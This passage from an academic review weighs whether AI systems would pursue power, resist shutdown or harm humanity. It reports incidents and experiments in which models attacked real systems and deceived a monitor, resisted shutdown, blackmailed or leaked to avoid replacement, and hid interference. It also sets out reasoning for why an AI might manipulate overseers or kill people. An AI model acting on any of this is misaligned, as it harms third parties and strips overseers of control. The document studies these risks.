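Later formal work gives the thesis modest support. Gallow finds that if an AI's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision. With more options, or a series of decisions, it leans toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. In one illustration, the most favored of three options has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least favored has 29%, so the bias is weak grounds for predicting catastrophe.

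Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent subgoal, but says that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would get the one it most preferred, whatever that was. The pursuit premise is therefore easier to defend for an AI that already satisfies the capability premise.

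### Goals that run out

How far an AI pursues a subgoal also depends on whether its final goal is open-ended or can be fully satisfied. With an open-ended goal, a large enough gain could outweigh a fixed concern for people. An AI that only has to fill one order of paperclips seems much safer.

Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring. In *Superintelligence* he considers an AI that wants to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. Counting again would make it slightly more confident, as would better sensors or a vast computer for working out how it might have gone wrong. If it cares about nothing else, all of these are worth pursuing, so a modest goal can justify unlimited precautions.

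The argument works only if precautions use up nothing the AI cares about. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a miscount, and each recount halves it. The first recount is worth half a millionth of the value of the goal, and the tenth is worth about a billionth. If the AI also cares about saving electricity, and the electricity for each recount matters to it slightly more than a billionth as much as the goal, it will stop before the tenth. A very small dislike of waste is enough, though developers would have to make sure that the AI has one. Removing people who might interfere is also a precaution, but a risky one, so an AI that has nearly completed its order may do better to cooperate.

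An AI may also have reason not to acquire resources because doing so takes time. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the milk. But in Russell's cancer example, the hurry causes the damage. The milk AI is harmless because its errand is easy. When a task is hard, an AI in a hurry has reason to take whatever might help, so a modest goal limits what it takes only if the goal can be achieved without taking much.

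### Models that call an act wrong and do it anyway

Thorstad doubts that misalignment will be severe, partly because language models understand morality so well. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said no, because the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. He adds that many examples of goal misgeneralization come from very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why, in one such example, it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests.

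But a chat like this tests only what a model says about an act, not what it does in the middle of a difficult job. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He allows that a superintelligent AI might have the first without the second, but says this needs an argument. Some evidence now bears on the question.

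In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the incidents. Anthropic then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too readily on those statements.

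In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an account, so it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but it then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

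Anthropic tested how much weight that conclusion deserved. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Researchers also reran the model from the point where it committed to the plan. Stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it admitted the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

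Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional one's. The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When researchers asked who had authorized this, it always admitted that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, though in most reruns it kept going. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task.

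Anthropic judged two behaviors to be misaligned: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has also arranged an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. The assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In that incident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

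These incidents weaken Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. The models could say what was wrong with their actions, and sometimes did, but often went ahead anyway. The problems with training are also no longer confined to toy systems. Anthropic found that when flawed training tasks made the proper solution unavailable, models tried things like guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. It also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed rewards. That version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did so.

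The tests before release also gave no warning of misalignment this serious, and one of the company's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Removing the model's written reasoning raised that figure to about 50%, because its talk of a simulation had made the actions look permissible to the monitor.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce the problem. In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way, so these figures may not carry over to the real world. Anthropic also found that more training on when to accept failure and respect boundaries reduced biased reasoning, and now thinks it was a mistake to leave some of that training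 out of Mythos 5.

This behavior is still far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The models sought money, credentials and access as means to an end, at other people's expense, so their behavior is decent evidence for Goal Pursuit. But the end was a single flag, a satiable goal, and complete success would have left humanity in charge. The models took these steps partly because they couldn't reach the flag by the intended route. They also gave too little weight to harming strangers, which looks like a milder form of catastrophic underweighting, but they did give it some weight. When a line of text stated unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original upload, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

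## Which subgoals conflict with human interests

An AI can pursue convergent subgoals without interfering with anyone, as the AI that buys its zinc does. Anyone who defends the conflict premise therefore has to say when pursuing a subgoal would hurt people, and the answer depends on the subgoal.

### One subgoal at a time

An AI's self-preservation conflicts with human interests only if people want to switch it off, or if the AI protects itself using things they need. Even then, the AI may not value its survival for its own sake. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, expect an advanced AI to want itself, or a successor with the same goals, to last until those goals are fully achieved. An AI that wants to survive only for this reason should give way to a better model with the same goals, and should let people switch it off once those goals are achieved. Experiments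 described below are relevant to both predictions.

Goal preservation causes conflict only if people want to change the AI's goal. This condition is easy to meet, because developers seldom get everything right the first time and would want to correct a wrong goal. If they did get the goal right, an AI that guards it against vandals is helping them. Some agents would have no reason to resist correction. Bostrom mentions agents whose final goal is partly about their own goals, such as one that wants to become compassionate. Similarly, an AI that wanted to have whatever goals its developers chose would welcome a correction.

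Self-improvement can harm people by using up resources such as electricity and computing power, or by making the AI more capable. If the factory AI becomes a better planner, a raid that it used to avoid may become worth trying, even though the improvement itself takes nothing from anyone. Bostrom thinks self-improvement would be most valuable to an AI with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Other agents may do better with less intelligence. The young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

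Whether better technology serves human interests also depends on the technology. A cheaper battery helps almost everyone, but a new weapon may not. Technology can hurt people unintentionally, as when the mechanized loom made handloom weavers' skills obsolete.

Resources are the most obvious source of conflict, because they are often what economists call rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. This is true of zinc, for example, but not of a mathematical proof. Rivalry leads to conflict only when the good is also scarce, so people don't fight over seawater, which is plentiful. Bostrom expects that, with mature technology, a single self-copying space probe could begin settling much of the observable universe. Most of the matter and energy it reached would be far from anyone who needed it. But an AI would start on Earth, where land, metals and electricity are scarce, and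 it might use a lot of them before it launched anything.

### Which kinds of power are zero-sum

Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three things that people mean when they say an AI would seek power:

- Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, or to direct what others do. Controlling all the iron on Earth counts, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons doesn't.
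- Goal robustness is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens. If two people take a bus to the airport, the one who can afford a taxi when the bus breaks down has more of it.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals. The idea is mainly useful to an observer who has to predict an agent's behavior without knowing what it wants.

The threat to people comes from an AI controlling resources. But Levinstein and Rushing argue that the kind of power nearly every agent with a distant goal has reason to seek is goal robustness, which may or may not require such control. An AI that wants to calculate pi might seize the chip factories, or it might be safer with a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

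Control of a fixed stock is zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Robustness to setbacks often isn't. Two travelers can both carry money for a taxi, and an AI that buys batteries in case of a power cut takes nothing from people. But robustness can be zero-sum when the setback is a human decision. If an AI ensures that its work will continue even when people want to stop it, people lose the control that it gains.

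Turner makes the opposite case in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, conjecturing that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." In other words, if an AI's goal differs from ours, the best way to achieve it will tend to be catastrophic for us, because taking power from us helps. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for having power. Only one of them can be king. Most of the things Ogre might want to do need resources, and Giant holds some of them, so Ogre can always gain by dethroning Giant.

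Turner allows for exceptions. An AI whose best plan is to do nothing would be misaligned but harmless, and an evil AI might ruin us without needing power for anything else. He also considers only a single smart AI acting on the world. He says that most agents don't simply maximize power, but that the same competition for resources usually applies. This is the conflict premise itself, and the example of Ogre and Giant doesn't establish it for ordinary agents, because the example has only one throne. Two shopkeepers who trade with each other can both become better able to get what they want. The conjecture is most plausible for an AI that has an open-ended goal and could take everything, since it couldn't use whatever it left to people for that goal.

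### Why resisting shutdown is not yet a catastrophe

Shutdown usually comes up when a skeptic objects that people could just switch off a dangerous AI, and the defender replies that it would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this reply requires the AI to resist when people ask it to stop and carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. It isn't enough that AIs sometimes avoid shutdown.

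He finds two gaps in the usual argument from instrumental convergence. The first, which he also finds in arguments about power-seeking generally, is that an AI may have other goals. If it also wants to respect people's wishes, it has a reason to stop when they ask. The second is that a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals. To predict that an AI would resist even then, one has to assume underweighting or swamping severe enough for it to accept the catastrophe.

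Thorstad raises similar doubts about two mathematical results. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request can change an AI's choice in the same way. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes will see ignoring a request as worse than carrying on without one. Thorstad is also confident that his dog won't eat him, even though it doesn't always do what he wants.

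The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have made it behave well in training. Most of those goals then favor carrying on in a new situation with many ways to carry on and one way to shut down. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this, because someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if he has never seen one.

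These objections are good, but the situations that matter are not a random sample. Suppose an AI that manages a power grid is about to cause a disaster. If it is making a mistake, a clear warning will probably stop it. If it knows about the disaster and doesn't care, it learns from the warning only that people are about to interfere. So the extra assumptions Thorstad asks for are largely the pursuit premise again. Anyone who accepts that premise has good reason to expect resistance. Without it, there is much less reason to expect a deliberate catastrophe that people would need to stop.

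Developers might also be able to train the resistance out. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs of a game. The agents chose between the lengths nearly at random and collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Thorstad thinks this has a drawback, because such an agent is just as likely to pass up extra time when it could use that time to do far more good.

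### The human veto as a cost

*The Veto Variable* offers a more general reason to expect conflict. People can stop an AI or change its goal at any time, and the paper argues that this is a cost for almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Let *X* be how much of its goal the AI would expect to achieve if people never intervened, *v* the chance that they do, and *L* the average loss when they do. The AI can then expect to achieve

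*X* − *vL*.

Suppose the factory AI would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if left alone, but there is a 5% chance that somebody stops it, which would reduce its output by 400 tonnes on average. The risk of being stopped then reduces its expected output by 20 tonnes, and lowering that risk to 1% would raise expected output by 16 tonnes. The same reasoning applies if the goal is digits of pi or games of chess. The AI could lower the risk by behaving well, making itself indispensable, or influencing or removing the people who decide whether to stop it.

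Even an AI that truly wants people to flourish, and so has no reason to kill everyone, may have a reason to manipulate the few who can switch it off. Suppose 1,000 people can do so, and the AI serves 8 billion people and judges outcomes by their total welfare. Ruining the lives of all 1,000 would lower the total by only about one part in 8 million, so a tiny improvement for everyone else would make up for it. This reasoning fails if the AI treats respecting people's autonomy as a rule it must not break, or if being governed by something they can't control is itself bad for all 8 billion.

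The paper concedes that its basic claim is "nearly analytic" (almost true by definition) once the conditions are attached, so the argument depends mostly on those conditions. One is that the AI must see no value in human intervention as a way to correct its goal or its mistakes. If the factory AI expects its overseers to catch errors that would lose it 30 tonnes, the veto gains it 10 tonnes overall, and it should want to keep the veto. A competent AI would know that it makes mistakes, which is a good reason to keep human oversight, though a weaker one once people can no longer spot those mistakes.

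The size of the incentive matters too. The factory AI stands to gain 16 tonnes, so it will leave its overseers alone if trying to influence them would use up or risk more than that. A well-behaved AI gives people little cause to intervene, so *v* is already small and the AI would gain little by reducing it. The argument is strongest for an AI that people have good grounds to stop. It shows that an AI doesn't need a strange or hostile goal to have some reason to weaken human control, but not that this reason usually outweighs the reasons against doing so.

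### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

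When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation, that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. The researchers ran a similar test with a stricter measure that counted even a brief delay as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of runs. Warning it in advance that it must allow the shutdown raised this to 84%, and stating clearly that shutdown took priority over the math problems raised it to 100% of 1,000 runs. Compliance was also 100% in two other versions, one in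 which the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini and one in which the shutdown came after the problems were finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the three versions where Gemini did.

This is good evidence against an inborn wish to survive, but it also fits instrumental convergence quite well, because an agent that wants to survive only to finish a task should let people switch it off afterwards. A commenter on the post objected along roughly these lines, saying that the models had followed the logic of convergence and merely cared more about explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that the tests show a narrow kind of convergence, tied to the current task, and give no further evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The narrow kind is enough for a conflict if an AI has a long task and people want to stop it halfway, though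 the conflict is mild if a clearer sentence in the prompt ends it.

### Experiments on replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would harm people. Sixteen models from several companies played an email assistant at a fictional firm. In the main version, the assistant had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement.

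The researchers also varied the motive. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and faced replacement by a model with the same priorities. In another, nobody threatened to replace it, but the firm was abandoning the model's goal, and a rival company asked the model for secret documents. The table gives the share of runs in which each of some of the models took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement with different goals | Blackmail: replacement with the same goals | Leaking documents: goal conflict, no replacement |
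|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as the instrumental argument predicts. It resisted being replaced by a model that would drop its goal, but not by one that would keep it. Claude Opus 4 usually resisted both replacements, which is harder to explain if survival is only a means to an end. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the new model's goals, and others just asserted that self-preservation was critical. When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, the only harmful act was a single leak.

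In scenarios with both a goal conflict and a threat, telling Claude Opus 4 not to blackmail or leak information reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. In another test, the prompt asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed only because it thought it was being tested, though what a model writes may not show what it believes.

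Anthropic itself points to other weaknesses. The model had no good alternatives, and the prompt put the affair right next to the threat, so the model may have taken blackmail as the obvious next step in the plot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found support for a similar explanation. They think Claude 4's safety training relied too heavily on ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar role the model fell back on what it had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

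They also trained a model on examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%, but adding the reasons for refusing to the examples reduced it to about 3%. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test. But a zero on a famous test is limited evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and document scenarios 48 times and found only refusals, some cut off by a length limit. It concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

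Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a fictional team was about to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and the AI running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes blocked or changed the work and said so. These rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by adjusting them to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

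Other follow-ups make it less clear that the models are trying to survive. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace an existing system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the newcomer. Most models favored whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%. But a model that simply argues for its assigned side would show the same bias without valuing its own survival. More reasoning usually reduced the bias, whereas if survival is a convergent subgoal, better planners should see its value more clearly.

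*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% when the prompt included another AI as a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models also acted to protect other models, even ones they recognized as uncooperative. Protecting an uncooperative model does little for the user's task, so the usual argument from convergence doesn't explain it. If the behavior carries over to real use, people and AIs could come into conflict for reasons that neither of the two original theses covers.

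*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality and not a probability estimate. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. The experiments do support a modest version of the conflict premise, that some models will act against people who block their goals, at least when the models have few other options. They provide little evidence about whether an AI with good alternatives would do the same.

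The table sets out when each subgoal leads to conflict and whether an AI could pursue it in a way that people could accept.

| Subgoal | Condition for conflict | Worst plausible harm | Compatible version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | People want to switch the AI off, or it protects itself with things they need | People can't stop an AI that is already causing a disaster | Yes: it keeps backups but shuts down on request |
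| Goal preservation | People want to correct the goal | A badly chosen goal becomes permanent | Yes, if the AI wants to be correctable or expects correction to help |
| Self-improvement | It uses scarce computing power or electricity, or makes an attack worthwhile | The AI becomes strong enough to win other conflicts | Yes, within limits that people set and can check |
| Better technology | It enables weapons, destructive industry or the loss of livelihoods | A weapon or industrial process kills most people | Yes, for technology that people also want and can control |
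| Resources | The resources are scarce and rival | People lose the land, energy or food they need to live | Yes, if the AI buys what it needs, uses unclaimed resources or has a satiable goal |

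## People as resources, obstacles and threats

An AI whose subgoals compete with human interests might still find it easier to avoid people than to hurt them. A driver who wants an empty road can simply set off earlier. Anyone who expects the conflict to be deadly therefore has to say why harming people would suit the AI better than working around them. Published arguments offer four reasons, and each has its own requirements:

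1. People hold useful resources. The AI could use the land, energy and matter that people depend on, including the matter in their bodies. This requires that taking these things gains the AI more than it costs, and that the AI doesn't care enough about people to give up the difference.
2. People might stop the AI or change its goal. This requires that they still can, and that killing or overpowering them works better than hiding from them or disarming them.
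3. People might build a rival AI. This requires that they still have the means to do so, and that the AI has no cheaper way to prevent it than harming them.
4. People might die as a side effect of the AI's projects, as fish do when somebody drains a lake to build on it. This requires projects big enough to ruin the conditions people live in, and an AI that won't pay for precautions.

None of these routes requires the AI to hate anyone.

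### A model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent shares out its stock of resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it gives each region a score for the state it has ended up in, and adds up the scores:

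*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.

The agent always chooses a plan with the highest possible total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose people live in one of the regions, and the agent has a way to extract resources from it that gives back, at every step, whatever it used, and at some point yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a cheap lunch. Let *u* be the best total the agent could get from all the other regions without the extracted resources, and *w* a higher total that it could get from them with those resources. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to the people's region, every optimal plan extracts something from it. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that

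*w* > *u* + *d*,

where *d* is the difference between the best and worst scores the region could get.

For example, suppose the factory AI can make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips using its own land, and there is enough zinc under an inhabited valley for another 300. An AI that is indifferent to the valley will mine it. So will an AI that values an intact valley as much as 200 tonnes of paperclips and a mined one at nothing, because mining gives a total of 1,300 and leaving the valley alone gives 1,200. But if an intact valley is worth 400 tonnes to the AI, leaving it alone gives 1,400, so the AI won't mine it.

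A region that people value will therefore stay untouched only if taking its resources yields no net gain, or if the agent values the region as it is more than what it could achieve with those resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a lack of net gain would protect Earth. A square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square meter hold about ten times that much chemical energy. They add that the much larger amounts of energy in space wouldn't be enough to protect Earth, because the agent can take both.

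An agent can also care about a region and still ruin it for the people there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, or it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may give more weight to those in some regions. If it gives no weight to the people's region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in the people's region except perhaps one. If it gives their region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there. Suppose the region reads 0110 and the people like it that way. An agent that cares only about this region will burn one 0 and use the energy to flip the other, which leaves X111.

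But this agent can only want more 1s, and no choice of weights would make it want 0110. An AI that valued the pattern people already had would protect it. So the example shows that caring about the place where people live isn't enough to protect them, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to care in a way that would.

The model also makes taking things look easier than it often is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a "cheap lunch" to building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Even solar panels don't strictly meet their definition, because of that initial energy deficit. A war over the valley would fit the definition far less well, since it would use up fuel and machines for good. The agent also knows exactly what each plan will achieve, so the model can't represent a raid with a 5% chance of success. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they are assuming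 something close to omniscience. Their agent trades with people only when trade gets it more than force would.

In the model, the agent cares only about the final state of each region, so it has no preferences about how long a plan takes or what it has to do along the way. Gallow thinks we shouldn't assume that an AI lacks such preferences. An AI that most wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn people into something else. The regions also affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so the model doesn't cover side effects such as smoke drifting from one region into the next.

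### Why indifference might be enough to kill

Yudkowsky and Soares think a real superintelligence would be close enough to the model for people to die. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it would want many strange things, and that keeping today's people alive and free wouldn't be the best way to get any of them. Soares expands on this in a post called *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an indifferent AI would have several reasons to kill us, each of them sufficient. It could burn the biosphere to speed up whatever else it was doing, it would want the Sun's energy, and people left to themselves might build another superintelligence.

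Even if people are obstacles to an AI, it may not have reason to kill them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, imagines an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill. To this AI, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. But it is often easier to go round a wall than to knock it down. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to begin by hiding copies of itself, building its own factories, and making sure that people can't set off nuclear weapons near them. None of that requires killing everyone, and an AI that still needed to hide would have good reason to avoid a massacre, which would draw attention to it. An AI would have more reason to kill people if it could do so suddenly, and if disarming them would leave them a real chance to recover.

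People who pose no threat themselves could still build a rival superintelligence, so the worry about rivals applies even to an AI that no army could defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with open-ended goals would prefer not to share the universe with others, since sharing would leave it with less. It also couldn't control when people finished the next superintelligence, so it might have to act before it was ready. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt to build one, especially since they would be trying to evade surveillance.

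A commenter on Soares's post replied that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point, that an AI with a strong enough advantage could keep people alive and harmless with few resources, though only if it cared enough. If this is right, the risk that an AI attacks people to stop them from making rivals is greatest while it is just strong enough to attack them but too weak to guard them.

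Removing people might also have disadvantages for the AI. Gallow found slight biases toward leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but these may not favor getting rid of people, even though people are unpredictable and might switch the AI off. A plan to exterminate humanity depends heavily on how humanity responds, so it may leave more to chance than leaving people alone would. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, because other thinking agents keep presenting the AI with new decisions. And people may be useful to the AI, depending on what it wants.

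Having more decisions to make isn't always an advantage, so Gallow's point about choices doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to spare anyone. A better reason is that killing people is hard to reverse. An AI that spares people this year can still kill them next year, but one that kills them can't easily bring them back if it later finds that it needed them. This is a reason to wait if waiting is safe, but a weak one if people are about to finish building a rival.

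### Deaths nobody planned

An AI could also kill people without aiming to do anything to them. Soares's example is a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun that would catch all its light and leave Earth to freeze. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, so any AI seeking a lot of matter and energy would have reason to start there. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, thinks a more likely danger is that rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate long before anyone built a Dyson sphere.

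Both stories need an AI that keeps expanding. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky considers the hope that AIs will use a few gigawatts and then stop. He replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. So it isn't enough for some AIs to be modest. But OpenAI would presumably also count an AI that dismantled the Sun as a failure. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect AIs that work hard, but showing that they would work hard at something ruinous takes a further argument, of the kind the pursuit premise needs.

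### The price of sparing humanity

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to people who think Earth is too small for a superintelligence to bother with. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the wealth of the businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

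Yudkowsky says that whether a rich person gives something away depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is. An AI that wanted people to live could spare the energy they need even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Christiano starts from similarly tiny figures and draws a more hopeful conclusion. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing people would reduce its resources mainly through delay. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month, and because the universe is expanding, galaxies are always passing out of reach. With so little at stake for the AI, even a very weak preference about people would decide whether it spared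 them. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year, and that human societies willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't much believe in. A weak preference could also lead the AI to kill people, for example if it wanted Earth in particular as the site for a data center.

Suppose the paperclip AI could eventually make a trillion tonnes of paperclips if it expanded at full speed, and that sparing people would reduce that total by a billionth, or 1,000 tonnes. An AI with no concern for people won't give up 1,000 tonnes to spare them, however many it has left. In the model above, its *d* is zero, so any gain from the people's region is enough for it not to spare them. But an AI that values human survival as much as 5,000 tonnes of paperclips will accept the loss, even though 5,000 tonnes is only a 200-millionth of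 what it could make. Yudkowsky is right about the first AI and Christiano is right about the second, so their dispute is about which of the two training would produce.

However, slight concern for people isn't always enough to save them. An AI that valued human survival only as much as 10 tonnes of material would let everyone die to gain more than that. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of material, and it would outweigh a slight concern for people if the AI valued each extra unit as much as the last. Rich people give money to minor causes partly because an extra dollar matters less to them than it once did. Extra material might never matter less to an AI with an open-ended goal.

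Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to replace us with an improved imitation, much as people trying to preserve nature might end up changing it deeply to stop wild animals from suffering. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all animals are people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

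These examples are a good answer to anyone who assumes that slight concern would lead to a pleasant future. They are less effective as an argument that everyone would die, because people survive in several of them. (Whether survival without control would be a catastrophe is a matter for the value premise.)

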